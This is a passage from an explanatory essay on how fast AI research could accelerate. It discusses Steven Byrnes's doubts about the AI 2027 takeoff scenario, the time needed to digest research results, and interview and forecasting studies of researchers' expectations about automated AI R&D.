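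The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes questioned whether so much work could remain. In October 2027 of the scenario, the company has 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking 57 times faster than a person. That month they do about 1.6 million years' worth of human research, which would take a team of 100 top researchers roughly 16,000 years. Byrnes asked what all those copies would be doing each day.

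One of the scenario's authors replied that the total depends on how much is lost by working in parallel. If the 330,000 copies achieve only as much as 100 researchers would at 50 times the copies' speed, the month's work falls to what a team of 100 would do in about 240 years. Because compute would be scarce, much of that work would go into designing experiments carefully and exploring theories that mostly lead nowhere.

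Byrnes, by contrast, doubts that large language models can ever become superintelligent, and thinks that a fundamentally different kind of AI will replace them. He guesses that once this new kind of AI can do anything importantly useful, it will take only dozens or hundreds of person-years of research to reach superintelligence.

That would make digestion nearly irrelevant to the length of takeoff. Suppose each round of research needs a month for training and testing, however fast the AI thinks. Two rounds would take two months, whereas fifty would take more than four years. There would also be few new results to verify and organise, and little time for a backlog to build up. Even a low limit on how much AI can speed up research would hardly matter, because 100 people could do 100 person-years of research in a year with no speed-up at all. An AI workforce the size of AI 2027's could do that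 much thinking in under three minutes. Most of the remaining delay would be the time needed to train the system, which Byrnes agrees isn't zero.

Byrnes has a good argument that the amount of research needn't grow with the number of subjects an AI must master. Language models can answer textbook questions about injection-moulding machines, though no AI developer has worked specifically on teaching them about those machines. But his argument is about the research needed to build a good learner, which would then need time to learn. If that learning took months of practice in the physical world, a short research programme wouldn't remove the delay.

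Digestion could also slow the search for the new paradigm. That would delay the start of takeoff without making takeoff longer, so years of slow progress could come just before a very sudden jump.

One respondent to Byrnes thinks the remaining work would take at least thousands of person-years. Frontier AI already receives hundreds or perhaps a few thousand person-years of work annually, and the gap between useful AI and superintelligence looks larger than a year's progress. He gave about a 5% chance to a takeoff at least as fast as Byrnes's scenario. His estimate has the advantage of drawing on actual research, but that research concerns the current kind of AI, which Byrnes expects to be replaced. The estimate is hard to test until somebody builds the new kind.

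### What researchers and forecasters expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were academics. The interviewers asked them whether they had read AI 2027 and how it compared with what they envisioned. They also asked how automated research would change the rate of AI progress, and whether it might feed back on itself. After noting that some thinkers expect an intelligence explosion, they asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?"

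Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 cited technical constraints as a reason to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers have seen more of the latest progress, but people who believe in fast progress are also more likely to join such companies.

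Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was validation, because AI can easily produce many ideas but has more trouble rejecting the bad ones. Their view is close to the sceptics' argument about verification.

The interviews show which arguments researchers find plausible, but not how common each view is, because Field and colleagues did not randomly select the 182 people they invited. They also didn't ask anyone for a probability or a length of takeoff.

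*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. For the main question, participants estimated the probability that effective compute, a measure that combines extra computing power and better algorithms, would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Growth is measured as a multiple of the starting level, so this would mean progress at least three times as fast.

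| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate but hardly changed the experts'. The experts did think a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. With so few participants, the medians could easily have been different.

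A threefold acceleration, which would compress three years of progress into one, is also far slower than the takeoffs in these forecasts. AI 2027 fits more than a century of human research into about a year. Both groups gave their answers more than a year before METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and neither has published an update that accounts for this estimate.
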